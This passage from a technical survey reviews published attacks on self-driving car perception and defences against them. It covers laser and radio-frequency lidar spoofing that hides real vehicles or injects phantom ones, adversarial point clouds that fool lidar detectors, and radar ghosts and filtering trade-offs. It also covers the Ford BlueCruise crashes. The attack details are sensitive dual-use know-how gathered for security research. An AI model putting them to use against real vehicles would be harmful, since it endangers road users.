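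Higher speed did not make removal less successful. It helps explain this that the direction to an approaching car changes slowly while the car is far away. From a few metres beside the road, the direction to a car travelling at 60 km/h changes by about 0.3 degrees per second when the car is 110 m away, and by about 14 degrees per second when it is 15 m away. At long range, precision is the harder problem, because a lidar 10 cm across spans only 0.05 degrees at 110 m.

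The team also injected a false wall into the data of an older lidar with a fixed firing pattern. The wall averaged about 1,000 points when the car was moving at 60 km/h and was 20 to 30 m away.

Finally, the researchers tested a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. Without interference, it stopped 7 m from an inflatable car, but when they used interference to remove the car's lidar points, the vehicle drove into it. The vehicle also stopped for a false wall made of injected points. These tests show that false lidar data can affect a real vehicle's braking, but under conditions that were easy for an attacker. The vehicle had an older lidar, drove at 5 km/h in the removal test and 15 km/h in the injection test, and found obstacles by grouping nearby points instead of using a neural network.

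### Electromagnetic interference

Radio-frequency signals can also interfere with a lidar. Its internal wiring acts as an unintended antenna, and a voltage induced in the receiving circuit can look like an echo. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested such signals on five commercial lidars. The signals shifted measured distances by up to about 10 cm, removed points, added false ones and shut lidars down.

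Some of these effects came from circuits that don't measure distance. Interference with the sensors that monitor the lidar's condition produced false fault readings, which made the lidar treat its point cloud as invalid. Interference with the beam-steering module shut it down until someone restarted it. The interference caused a shutdown only from within half a metre, but a pedestrian could be that close to a car stopped at a traffic light.

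Jin and colleagues used radio waves to inject more than 16,000 false points into a VLP-16 lidar, over twice as many as Sato and colleagues injected into the same model with lasers. Laser light has to enter through the receiver's optics, so it affects only part of each rotation. Radio waves can reach the circuit whichever way the lidar is facing, and the false points they produced formed a ring almost all the way around it.

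They could also control the shape of the points, and they injected a fake pedestrian into both the VLP-16 and a 16-beam RoboSense lidar, the same two models used in the laser experiments in *PLA-LiDAR*. The VLP-16 is therefore not the only lidar into which attackers can inject chosen shapes. It was the only one among the nine that Sato and colleagues tested, but they did not test the RoboSense.

Radio interference doesn't have to be aimed nearly as precisely as a laser, but its range is shorter. Jin and colleagues tried to hide their own vehicle from a detector using a VLP-16 lidar on a car moving at under 10 km/h. They succeeded in 436 of 500 frames (87.2%) while following the car, and in 167 of 200 frames (83.5%) from the roadside, within 4 m. In stationary tests, they hid an object at a distance of up to 5.5 m. They did not test a commercial self-driving car, whose shielding and additional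 sensors might change the result.

### Protections still in development

When false pulses flood a lidar, the true echo still reaches the receiver, but the lidar normally keeps only the strongest peaks and deletes the rest of the signal. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole signal and trains a neural network to find the true echoes in it.

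Their method uses lidars that receive light from several directions at once. An outside beam is wider than the lidar, so every receiver records the same false pulses at the same time. The true echoes differ between receivers because each comes from a different part of the scene. With a production-ready lidar, the network recovered 92% of hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% while driving, although it was trained only on synthetic data.

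*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype chip that is instead meant to reject false pulses before they become points. The chip is designed to send pairs of pulses, randomly varying the gap between them and their relative strength. The lidar accepts a return only if both the measured gap and the measured strength ratio match what it sent, within tolerances τ and ε respectively. Distance weakens both pulses equally, so a pair sent at strengths of 5 and 3 should return in the same ratio from any object.

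With a pedestrian 40 m away, 73% of the measurements survived interference, compared with none when the check was off. This is promising, but the team ran the experiment indoors and only imitated the finished system, by scanning the scene at two laser strengths and applying the check to the recordings afterwards. They also used the 2023 removal method rather than the stronger one that later defeated fingerprints based on timing alone.

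Lidars that use chirps, like the Aeva sensor in the long-range tests described earlier, have some protection because they mix each return with their own outgoing light, so they respond only weakly to light from another laser. Nonaka and colleagues consider these sensors too expensive for many cars, and Sato and colleagues did not include any in their study of nine lidars.

### How realistic the attacks are

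Researchers disagree about how hard it is to spoof a moving lidar. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) states that spoofing is hard to sustain against a moving vehicle because it needs precise aiming, tight synchronization and continuous contact. That is true of adding fake points in a chosen shape. Removing real points with a stream of pulses does not need synchronization, and researchers sustained this for several seconds against a car at 60 km/h in the 2025 road tests. However, they used specialized aiming equipment on a straight, flat road and knew the lidar's height in advance. Hills, bends and other traffic would make aiming harder.

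A lidar's generation matters more for adding points than for erasing them. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for testing how detectors respond to altered points, simulates attackers who synchronize their signals using published scan patterns. Its results apply best to older lidars, because newer ones use varied timing and fingerprints that prevent this synchronization.

None of these experiments appears to have taken place in rain or fog. Bad weather might not protect the lidar, because an outside pulse crosses the fog once, while a true echo crosses it twice. In fog with 100 m visibility, a pulse from a source 50 m away keeps about 22% of its clear-air strength, compared with about 5% for an echo from the same distance. But fog would make the lidar harder to find and track from far away.

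A car with several lidars is harder to attack if their views overlap. The 2025 aiming system could follow only one lidar, though Sato and colleagues argue that an attacker could use several systems. They also expect most areas around a car to be covered by only one lidar, because lidars that scan the same area can interfere with each other.

All the attacks in these studies were research experiments, and none of the studies reports an attack by criminals or vandals on a public road. Before publishing their road tests, Sato and colleagues informed companies that use lidar in self-driving cars. The researchers note that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own protections, but they could not test Waymo's lidars because the company doesn't sell them on the open market.

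## Why lidar networks accept false objects and miss real ones

The detector partly determines whether false points in a point cloud produce a phantom object and whether missing points hide a real one. In training, it learns what a car's points usually look like, but not necessarily which arrangements of points are physically possible.

### From false points to false cars

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They used a laser to produce false points in a real lidar, then added those points to Apollo's recordings of streets in Sunnyvale, California. Apollo detected no false obstacle, even when they moved the points to 100 different angles around the car and then tried 100 random patterns of 160 points each.

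They then used an optimization algorithm to shift the false points as a group, within the limits of what the laser could produce. Apollo's network divides the ground into a grid and estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle, and the algorithm shifted the points to raise that probability at a chosen place. With 60 points, it created an obstacle a few metres ahead of the car in about 75% of attempts. This was a white-box attack, because the algorithm needed the network's internals to calculate which changes would help.

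Apollo's processing contributed to the error. One phantom made with 20 false points contained 283 points in Apollo's output, because the software had grouped real reflections from the road with the false ones. Apollo summarizes each grid cell by a few figures, such as the number of points and their average and maximum height. Cao and colleagues concluded that this loses height information that would help separate an object from the ground. Apollo classified every phantom as a vehicle, although the algorithm used to create the phantoms didn't target any particular class.

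### Sixty points instead of 2,000

A real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points in KITTI recordings. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) investigated why 60 fake points were enough to make a network detect a car there. They noted that a real car returns so few points when it is far away or when something hides most of it.

The number of lidar points a car returns falls with the square of its distance, so a car that returns 2,000 points at 6 m returns 60 at about 35 m. At 10 m it returns 720, or 60 if a van hides eleven twelfths of it. A useful detector has to recognize the car from 60 points in either case. But neither distance nor occlusion can explain 60 points from an unobstructed car 6 m ahead, because a real car there would stop about 2,000 beams. The other 1,940 or so have apparently passed straight through the car,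 and many have returned from the road or buildings behind it, which is evidence that the car isn't real.

Sun and colleagues showed that detectors accept a nearby car with few lidar points even when nothing is blocking the view of it. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved each set to a clear spot 5 to 8 m ahead. They tested PointPillars, PointRCNN (which processes individual points instead of cells), and a newer version of Apollo. All three detected every relocated car, and the confidence score changed by less than 10% in 99.5% of cases. The results were almost the same for 100 cars taken from more than 30 m away. All three detectors accepted one set of only 38 points as a nearby car.

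Sun and colleagues attribute false detections to two otherwise useful features of the networks. Convolutional layers process nearby points together, so the network may never connect a hidden car with the van hiding it, which may be many metres closer to the lidar. It therefore learns to detect a whole car from a fragment, whether or not anything is hiding the rest. Detectors are also largely insensitive to position, which lets them recognize cars in places where the training data had none, but also lets them mistake points as sparse as a distant car's for a car at close range.

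This weakness allowed a black-box attack, which needs no knowledge of the networks. More than 60 points copied from hidden or distant cars, or generated from a 3D model of a car, produced a phantom in over 80% of KITTI frames on all three detectors. By contrast, 20 sets of points that the 2019 method had optimized against Apollo all failed on PointPillars and PointRCNN. Most of these tests were digital, but Sun and colleagues also produced two sets of points with a laser in the laboratory. These succeeded 75% to 98% of the time when inserted into KITTI frames, depending on the detector.

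Sun and colleagues tested PointPillars and PointRCNN at successive stages of training on ordinary data and found that the attack succeeded more often as the detectors became more accurate. They then added two 60-point fakes to every training frame. This lowered the attack's success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, but accuracy on the hardest real cars, which are mostly hidden, fell by more than 10%. This would be expected if the networks judge a car mainly by the points inside its box, where a fake and a mostly hidden car look alike. A network that learns to reject one therefore tends to reject the other. Checking separately for beams that pass through a detected car worked much better.

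### Nine newer detectors

*ATLAS*, published in June 2026, tests nine detectors from 2021 or later. It simulates attacks in the 195 validation drives of the Waymo Open Dataset, alternating 3.2 seconds of normal data with 3.2 seconds of altered data.

To inject a phantom, the software places points recorded from a real vehicle on the road ahead. It removes false points that a real object would hide and true points that lie behind a false one on the same beam. These phantoms are therefore more consistent with occlusion than those of Sun and colleagues, though they may still have too few points for their distance. The hardest version uses 500 to 1,000 points. The phantom either stays in one place on the road or keeps a constant distance from the moving car.

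For removal, the software deletes points from a sector centred on a real vehicle. The share it deletes comes from measurements Sato, Suzuki and colleagues made for their 2025 road tests. A 20-degree sector loses all its points, but a 60-degree sector, the widest, loses only 90% because the interference is spread more thinly.

An injection succeeds if the detector draws a box whose IoU with the phantom's intended box is at least 0.7. A removal succeeds if no box reaches that IoU with the real vehicle's box. The table shows success rates for the hardest fixed-position injection and for two of the six removal widths. The clean score is the detector's mAP on unaltered data, as a percentage.

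| Detector | Input | Clean score | Injection | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 frame | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 frame | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 frame | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 frame | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| LoGoNet | 1 frame and cameras | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 frames | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
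| MSF-4f | 4 frames | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 frames | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 frames | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Nearly all the detectors missed nearly every vehicle when all the points were removed, but PTT still found half of the vehicles when a tenth of the points remained. *ATLAS* concludes that detectors that score better on clean data withstand point removal better but accept more phantom objects.

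However, the number of frames seems to matter more than accuracy. DSVT's clean score is almost as high as MSF-8f's, but it uses one frame and accepted far fewer phantoms (37% against 54%). CenterPoint accepted 32% with one frame and 45% with four. This makes sense for a phantom at a fixed place, because once the software has corrected for the car's own movement, the false points from successive frames pile up in the same spot, as a real parked car's would. When only some of a real object's points are removed, the same stacking gives the detector more true points.

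For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the phantoms scored above 0.7, so they were not all borderline detections that a higher confidence threshold would filter out. They also had almost no effect on mAP, because one extra box counts for little among all the real objects in a drive. MSF-8f's mAP fell only from 74.4 to 74.1 under an attack that succeeded more than half the time, so a carmaker that tracked only mAP would hardly notice the problem.

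The success rule probably understates the danger of injection and overstates the danger of removal. It doesn't count a phantom car as a success if the detector places it half a metre to one side of its intended position, although the self-driving car might still brake for it. The rule also counts a real car as hidden when the detector finds it but places it that far out of position.

LoGoNet combines lidar with camera images, and the attacks altered only the lidar data. It still accepted 37% of the phantoms, the same share as DSVT, which uses no cameras. When the attack removed all of a vehicle's lidar points, LoGoNet missed the vehicle every time, even if it was plainly visible in the images. LoGoNet attaches image features to occupied lidar voxels and to boxes it has already proposed, so it has nothing to attach them to in a region without lidar points. *ATLAS* also points out that LoGoNet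 uses images to enrich the lidar features and never explicitly checks whether the two sensors agree.

### How much earlier frames help

A detector that uses several frames could in principle flag a car that suddenly appears or vanishes. *ATLAS* measured how errors develop as an attack starts and stops. With a 40-degree removal, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of the targeted vehicles when only the newest of its four frames was altered, and about 90% when all four were. After the attack stopped, one clean frame reduced the miss rate to about 15%, although the other three frames were still altered. PTT's miss rate fell just as abruptly, from about 85% to 10%, while 31 of the 32 sets of detections in its memory were still affected.

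The newest frame therefore has much more influence than any other. This design makes sense because a moving car's older points are in the wrong place. The older frames still helped CenterPoint-4f, which missed about half as many vehicles with three clean frames in memory as it did with none.

### Training with pasted objects

*ATLAS* suggests that a common training method also makes networks accept phantoms. A typical frame contains few vehicles and even fewer cyclists, so developers copy the points of labelled objects from other recordings and paste them into the frame. The SECOND detector introduced this method in 2018, and *Advancements in Point Cloud Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2023) describes it as one of the most common ways to enlarge lidar training data.

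According to *Real3D-Aug* (2022), the original version picks objects at random and inserts them unchanged. It removes any that collide with another object but doesn't check whether the lidar's beams could have reached them. *What You See is What You Get* (2019) gives the example of a trailer pasted behind a wall that should hide it. The label marks the trailer as real, so training rewards the network for detecting an object that contradicts the rest of the scene, much as an injected phantom often does.

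Researchers have proposed several corrections, mostly to improve accuracy. Software can delete either the pasted objects that would be hidden or the real points in front of them. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) compared several pasting methods with no pasting, and its detector performed best on cars when the pasted objects were moved to places with realistic distances and occlusion. Few researchers have examined what a network learns from the unrealistic scenes. *Real-Aug* (2023) calls systematic research on the scenes' scan patterns "woefully insufficient".

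*ATLAS* tested its explanation by adding a memory module to PHiM, which processes each sweep sector by sector. The module predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied, combines this prediction with the current points, and filters out doubtful cells before the detector draws any boxes. The paper compared PHiM with and without the module, training both versions on a twentieth of the Waymo data. The module reduced the success rate of the widest removal attack from 87% to 82%, but made no real difference when all the points were gone. It made injection attacks more successful in five of six settings, raising their success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points across all six.

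*ATLAS* argues that errors building up over time are unlikely to explain this, because the module works within a single frame, and that the result supports the pasting explanation. This evidence is weak because a module that carries nothing from one frame to the next cannot show what happens in detectors that do, such as MSF and PTT. The module also raised PHiM's clean score from 49.0 to 54.3, and Sun and colleagues had already found that detectors accept more phantoms as they become more accurate.

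A direct test would be to train the same detector with and without pasting, then inject the same phantoms into both versions. *ATLAS* didn't do this. If all nine detectors were trained on pasted objects, pasting alone can't explain why some accepted more phantoms than others. Sun and colleagues' explanation was that networks identify a car by its own points and ignore what surrounds it, which could also be true of a network that had never trained on a pasted car. Pasting may well make the problem worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

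### Losing the parts that matter most

Detectors also rely on some parts of an object more than others, which makes real objects easier to hide. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) tested this in PointPillars and SECOND. It estimated how much each lidar point contributed to a detection by measuring how strongly the output responded to changes in that point, then combined the results from many scenes into a map of a typical car. Points along the car's outline mattered most, and those near its centre mattered little.

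They then divided the area around each car into one-degree slices, as measured from the lidar, and removed or displaced the points in some of them in software. PointPillars missed every KITTI car 5 to 8 m away once they altered the 30 most important slices. When they chose slices at random, they had to alter all 50 to get the same result. On nuScenes, altering 20 slices chosen with the map hid 96.6% of cars. Simulations of two earlier methods, which altered 20 slices around the car's centre, hid 73.5% and 78.3%.

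You et al. conclude that detectors concentrate their evidence in a small part of each object. This is overstated for nearby cars, where 30 slices are more than half of the area. Three slices were enough to hide 97% of pedestrians, but they cover most of the body of a person 60 cm wide and 10 m away, who spans only about 3.4 degrees.

Different detectors depend on the same parts, which may be the more important finding. A map made with PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, more than SECOND's own map did (88.1%). A map made from KITTI data worked as well on nuScenes as one made from nuScenes. An attacker could therefore prepare an attack without knowing which detector a car uses. Running two lidar detectors side by side may also add little protection, because the same missing points can make both fail (a common-cause failure).

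### Pillars, voxels and individual points

Chandorkar and colleagues compared two pillar-based detectors, PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt, with two voxel-based ones, CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D. They ran four white-box attacks, which used each network's internals to choose which points to add, remove or move, or how to disrupt the features the network computes from the points. The table shows how much of its average precision each detector lost on cars in nuScenes.

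| Detector | Cells | Points added | Points removed | Points moved | Features disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Pillars | 85.4% | 25.9% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | 32.2% | 24.6% | 20.2% | 8.0% |
| CenterPoint | Voxels | 3.9% | 15.1% | 65.5% | 16.6% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | 7.8% | 20.6% | 38.9% | 17.5% |

Shifting the points hurt the voxel detectors most. A point that moves up or down stays in the same pillar, but voxels also divide space by height, so even a small shift can move a point into a different voxel and change the features of both voxels.

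Adding points hurt the pillar detectors most. PointPillars computes 64 features for each point and keeps only the largest value of each feature in a pillar, so one added point can replace values from the real points. PillarNeSt also uses the average, which may be why added points hurt it less.

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that pillar detectors are more robust than voxel detectors, but they chose at least one attack to suit each detector's weaknesses, expecting added points to harm pillars and moved points to harm voxels. Which design looks safer therefore depends on which attacks one considers realistic. The spoofing experiments described earlier added and removed thousands of points but could place them only to within about 10 cm, so moving individual points by small, calculated amounts would be much harder. This makes pillars' weakness to added points more worrying than voxels' weakness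 to moved points.

Denser data did not protect detectors against moved points. On Waymo, whose main lidar has twice as many beams as the one in nuScenes, this attack cut average precision for cars by 91.0% in CenterPoint and 88.5% in FocalFormer3D. Across the four detectors, the attacks mostly caused missed objects rather than false ones. On nuScenes, detection generally worsened more for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than for cars, probably because they have fewer points to lose.

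PointRCNN processes individual points, which preserves more detail than sorting them into cells, as PointPillars does. Sun and colleagues found that phantoms generally received lower confidence scores from PointRCNN, though the attack still usually succeeded on both networks. They also tested two designs that add a view from the lidar's position to the usual view from above. In this front view, a car and the van hiding it appear side by side, so a network could learn that the van is the reason the car has missing points. Both designs accepted phantoms as often as the original PointPillars. When the researchers blanked out the front-view features, accuracy fell only slightly, which showed that the networks had learned to rely mainly on the view from above.

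Chandorkar and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, *LiDAttack* (2024), which uses a search method modelled on evolution to find a few points that make a detector miss an object. It typically lowered average precision by less than 2.6%, and they concluded that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. That conclusion is too broad, because the black-box attacks in *ATLAS* and by Sun and colleagues often worked. Those attacks succeeded because they added the shape of an entire car or removed most of a real one, and an attacker can make such large changes to the input without knowing anything about the network.

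### Why success rates are hard to compare

*LiDAttack* reports success rates of up to 90% for its attack, while Chandorkar and colleagues found a 2.6% loss of average precision. The two results may be compatible. The 90% figure is the best result among several detectors and settings, and it is a success rate for individual objects. Average precision also depends on false detections and on confidence scores across a whole dataset.

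Sun and colleagues succeeded over 80% of the time with little more than 60 injected points, while the hardest *ATLAS* injection used 500 to 1,000 points and succeeded 32% to 54% of the time. These results don't show that newer detectors are harder to fool, because the tests differed. Sun and colleagues counted any vehicle detected at the target position with enough confidence, whereas *ATLAS* also required the box to match closely. The phantoms were also at different distances, and the detectors had trained on different datasets.

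Removal rates also depend on how a study treats objects that the detector would have missed anyway. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 100 pedestrians in normal data, and an attack hides 35 of the other 70. A study that counts every missed pedestrian reports a success rate of 65%, while one that leaves out the first 30 reports 50%. *ATLAS* uses the first method. Chandorkar and colleagues use the second, but they also count a correct detection as a failure if its confidence falls below 0.15. In their Waymo results, their success rates differed from the standard ones by at most two percentage points. The difference would be much larger in cases like the 2025 road tests, where one detector missed a nearby pedestrian about half the time without any interference.

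Most of these rates also describe single frames, while a driving system acts on a sequence. If a detector misses a car in half of all frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it for a full second (ten frames) is about one in a thousand. But a sustained attack removes much the same points in each frame, so the misses are unlikely to be independent. A 50% miss rate could then mean that half of the cars stay hidden for the whole second.

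## Radar errors from reflections, filtering and interfering signals

Fog and snow weaken radar waves far less than laser light, so radar can often still find a car when lidar cannot. But radar's longer wavelength causes errors that lidar mostly avoids. Many more surfaces reflect radar waves like mirrors, and radar measures the direction of each echo less precisely.

### Ghosts beyond the guardrail

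A surface reflects radar waves like a mirror if its bumps are small compared with the wavelength. At 77 GHz, the bumps can be up to about half a millimetre high when the waves arrive head-on, or about 2 mm when they arrive at 14 degrees to the surface. Guardrails, tunnel walls and the sides of trucks are often smooth enough.

Radar can detect a vehicle that does not exist, called a ghost, when part of its signal returns by an indirect path. Engineers call this multipath. Suppose a radar is tracking a car 40 m ahead, with a guardrail 5 m to the right. Part of the signal bounces off the car, then off the guardrail, and back to the radar. This trip is 81.2 m long instead of 80 m, so the radar measures a distance of 40.6 m. Because the signal arrives from 14 degrees to the right, the radar places a second vehicle there, almost 5 m beyond the guardrail.

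A signal that takes the same path in reverse (radar, guardrail, car, radar) travels the same distance but returns from the direction of the real car. It only adds a point 0.6 m farther away, which is within the car's length. A signal that reflects off the guardrail on both the way out and the way back creates a ghost at 41.2 m, exactly where a mirror would show the car.

*RISE* (2025), a study of indoor radar, considers these paths and one more, on which the signal bounces from a person to a wall and back to the person. It ignores longer paths because the signal fades quickly with each bounce. Its software treats the nearest strong echo as the real person, since the direct path is always the shortest. This is reasonable in a room with one person, but on a road, a truck may block the direct path to a car while the path via the guardrail stays open. The car's nearest echo is then a ghost.

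Speed doesn't distinguish a ghost from a real vehicle either. If the car ahead is closing at 10 m/s, its mirror image closes at about 9.7 m/s, so tracking software registers an object that moves like a vehicle.

The ghost's position is more useful for identifying it. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost Points Matter*, used a single radar to detect distant vehicles in a tunnel, where the ghosts appeared outside the road. But a car can rule out such ghosts by position only if it knows where the road ends, and some ghosts appear in a lane. For example, the signal can bounce off the car ahead, then off the radar's own car, then off the car ahead again. This creates a ghost in the same lane at twice the distance and twice the closing speed.

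### Coarse angles and missing heights

One degree spans 1.75 m at a distance of 100 m, which is half the width of a typical lane. A radar that is wrong by two degrees can therefore place a car that is on the hard shoulder in the lane beside it. Blurring can also merge two objects into one. Two cars 7 m apart, on either side of an empty lane, are separated by 4 degrees at 100 m. A radar that can only distinguish objects at least 5 degrees apart may report them as a single object in the middle of the empty lane.

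Automotive radars often measure height less accurately than horizontal position, because many have few or no vertically stacked antennas. At a distance of 100 m, a bridge 5 m above the road is only 2.6 degrees above the horizontal for a radar mounted at 0.5 m. The bridge also approaches the radar at almost the same speed as a truck stopped under it. If the car is driving at 30 m/s, the two speeds differ by 0.03 m/s, but a radar that measures for 13 ms can only separate speeds at least about 0.15 m/s apart. Without height measurement, the bridge and the truck look like the same stationary object.

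The bridge and an obstacle on the road become easier to tell apart as the car approaches, because the bridge passes out of the top of the radar beam and its echo fades. But the car may need to start braking before then. Newer radars measure height, and Leitgeb and colleagues expect this to reduce false detections. In the K-Radar data they used, however, each vertical cell covers one degree, so the bridge at 100 m is only two or three cells above the road ahead.

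### Weak echoes beside strong ones

Radar beams are wide, so the signal spreads out on the way to an object and its echo spreads out again on the way back. As a result, the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance and is 16 times weaker at twice the range. Its strength also depends on the object's size and material, and a truck can easily return a hundred times as much energy as a pedestrian.

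A plain row of antennas also registers each echo in directions it didn't come from, at up to about a twentieth of its true strength. If a truck's echo is 100 times as strong as that of a pedestrian next to it, the truck can leave a false trace up to about five times as strong as the pedestrian's echo. Designers can suppress these traces by giving the outer antennas less weight, but this widens the main beam and makes the angular resolution even coarser.

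Doppler measurement helps distinguish a pedestrian from a parked truck if the pedestrian is walking towards the radar, because even a speed of 1 m/s clearly separates the two echoes. It helps much less if the pedestrian is standing beside the truck or crossing the car's path.

### What filters discard

Engineers can remove many false echoes by raising the threshold of the CFAR filter, which keeps only echoes that stand out from their surroundings. Doubling the threshold reduces an object's maximum detection range by 16%, so a pedestrian who was just detectable at 80 m would then be detectable only within 67 m.

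A more drastic filter discards stationary objects. The car measures its own speed, so anything straight ahead that approaches at that speed must be standing still. This filter removes bridges, signs and guardrails, but it also removes broken-down cars.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 drew official attention to this trade-off. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, hit a stationary car on a highway at night, at about 75 mph in San Antonio and 72 mph in Philadelphia. Three people died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the car's response was limited because Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down above 65 mph for vehicles that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs,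 overpasses and bridge abutments. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gives the limit as 62 mph in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025).

Ford told the NTSB that false detections become more likely at long range, and a car at high speed has to react at long range. The bridge in the example is harder to distinguish from an obstacle on the road when it is far away, because it appears at a lower angle. At 72 mph, a car braking gently at 3 m/s² needs about 170 m to stop, and from that distance the bridge is only 1.5 degrees above the radar. At 45 mph, the car needs 67 m, and the bridge is 3.8 degrees above the radar.

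Automatic emergency braking is a separate system in these cars and has no such speed limit for vehicles, but it needs high confidence from the radar and camera together. Data recorded by the Philadelphia car show that two seconds before impact, the system registered a moving car 71 m ahead, probably one that had just swerved around the obstruction. It did not register the stopped car, then 64 m away, until 0.4 seconds before impact, at 15 m. The camera had found no threat, so the NTSB thinks this detection most likely came from the radar. Confidence was too low for emergency braking, and the system requested a warning no more than 0.2 seconds before the crash.

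The cruise-control filter explains only part of this crash, because even full braking for the last 0.4 seconds would have slowed the car by only about 9 mph. The main problem was the late detection. The recording doesn't show whether the software had discarded earlier echoes from the stopped car, because it covers only two seconds and only the lead vehicle. Both drivers were also supposed to be watching the road, but the NTSB found that one was distracted by the car's touchscreen and the other was impaired and probably using a phone.

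NHTSA also collected 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash, involving BlueCruise cars and other Ford models with similar assistance. Among them it found a pattern of drivers complaining that cruise control hadn't reacted to a stopped or slow vehicle, forcing them to brake hard.

Drivers of other manufacturers' vehicles have reported the opposite problem, braking for no visible reason. In *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), NHTSA reviewed 347 such reports among about 250,000 Daimler trucks, 24 of them involving a crash. In *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it reviewed 475 reports among about 295,000 Honda cars, with three alleged crashes. Both rates are roughly 1.5 reports per thousand vehicles, though many drivers presumably never report false braking. NHTSA names no faulty sensor in either investigation, so these figures do not measure how often radar causes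 the problem.

The truck investigation suggests that false braking depends on the braking system's design. Some trucks of the same models and years had another supplier's system and drew significantly fewer complaints. To tell whether that system was better, one would also need to know how many real obstacles each system missed.

### What networks gain from fuller radar data

A network that processes the radar map before CFAR filtering can in principle avoid part of this trade-off. It can detect a car by the pattern of distances, speeds and heights that cars usually produce, rather than by the strength of each cell.

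The results for Leitgeb and colleagues' network, RADE-Net, are the best recent evidence on real bad weather. The table gives percentage average precision for cars on the K-Radar dataset. RTNH, the dataset's baseline radar network, keeps only part of each radar map. The lidar column gives the highest score among three lidar detectors in each type of weather.

| Weather | Best lidar detector | RTNH (radar) | RADE-Net (radar) |
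|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.2 | 49.9 | 60.7 |
| Overcast | 69.6 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 52.8 | 85.4 |
| Rain | 53.7 | 42.0 | 55.4 |
| Sleet | 49.9 | 41.5 | 63.6 |
| Light snow | 63.4 | 50.6 | 68.6 |
| Heavy snow | 37.2 | 44.5 | 67.6 |

RADE-Net beat the lidar detectors by more than 30 points in fog and heavy snow. It led by less than two points in rain and trailed by more than 20 in normal weather. The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of sensor, since the older RTNH used the same radar but beat the best lidar detector only in fog and heavy snow.

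Comparing weather conditions down a column is misleading. RADE-Net scored 25 points higher in fog than in normal weather, although fog can't make a car easier for radar to detect. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute this to differences in how many labelled cars the recordings contain and how far away those cars are. The lidar results support this explanation, since all three lidar detectors scored between 5 and 17 points lower under overcast skies than in normal weather, even though clouds don't interfere with a laser. Comparing sensors within one row is safer because they recorded the same scenes.

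It is also unclear how much of RADE-Net's success comes from the fuller data. It scored 64.1 over all weather conditions, against 47.4 for RTNH. But RTNH+, an improved version of RTNH that still filters the map first, had already reached 57.6. Keeping more of the data can therefore explain at most 6.5 points of RADE-Net's lead, and some of those may come from the rest of its design. One component that lets the network draw on a wider neighbourhood around each cell added 5.7 points by itself. This makes sense because a car's echo spreads over many cells and the surroundings help to identify it.

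Fuller data has not solved the problem of weak echoes. In the version trained on all types of road user, average precision for pedestrians was about 1% in normal weather and in rain, and 15% in fog. The network also struggled to tell cars from buses and trucks, which reflect radar in similar ways. Its average precision for cars was about seven points lower when it had to distinguish them from other road users. For buses and trucks, it was 1% in rain but 69% in light snow. Rain doesn't weaken radar nearly enough to explain that gap, so the rain recordings may have contained few trucks or unusual ones.

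The step that condenses each radar map was also far too slow for a moving car. It took 1.1 seconds per frame, though Leitgeb and colleagues had not yet optimized it.

### Small datasets and a single radar

K-Radar is the only large dataset Leitgeb and colleagues know of that combines radar maps that include height, 3D bounding boxes and several kinds of weather. It has about 35,000 frames, compared with around 230,000 lidar frames in the Waymo Open Dataset. Of the alternatives they list, CARRADA contains 21 minutes of driving, and UWCR contains only recordings from a stationary vehicle. Researchers can't easily pool the datasets because they store different stages of the radar's processing and label objects in different ways.

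A network trained on one of these datasets learns how echoes look on one particular radar. The number and spacing of the antennas determine how far each echo smears sideways, and the chirp determines how far it smears in distance. If a manufacturer doubles the width of the antenna row, a car's smear becomes half as wide, and the network may no longer recognize the car. A lidar detector faces a similar change when it is moved from a 64-beam sensor to a 32-beam one. Leitgeb and colleagues trained and tested RADE-Net only on K-Radar, so their results don't measure how much accuracy it would lose on a different radar.

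The network also learns to ignore background patterns, such as reflections from a type of guardrail that is never labelled as an object in the training data. This can remove familiar clutter better than a fixed threshold does, but the network may report a phantom object on a road with different barriers. It may also ignore a stopped vehicle that produces a similar pattern.

Many of these errors would not affect standard evaluation scores. The K-Radar evaluation counts only objects inside a narrow corridor, and the ghost in the guardrail example was outside it, 10 m to the right. A network could report that ghost in every frame without lowering its score.

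### Interference between cars' radars

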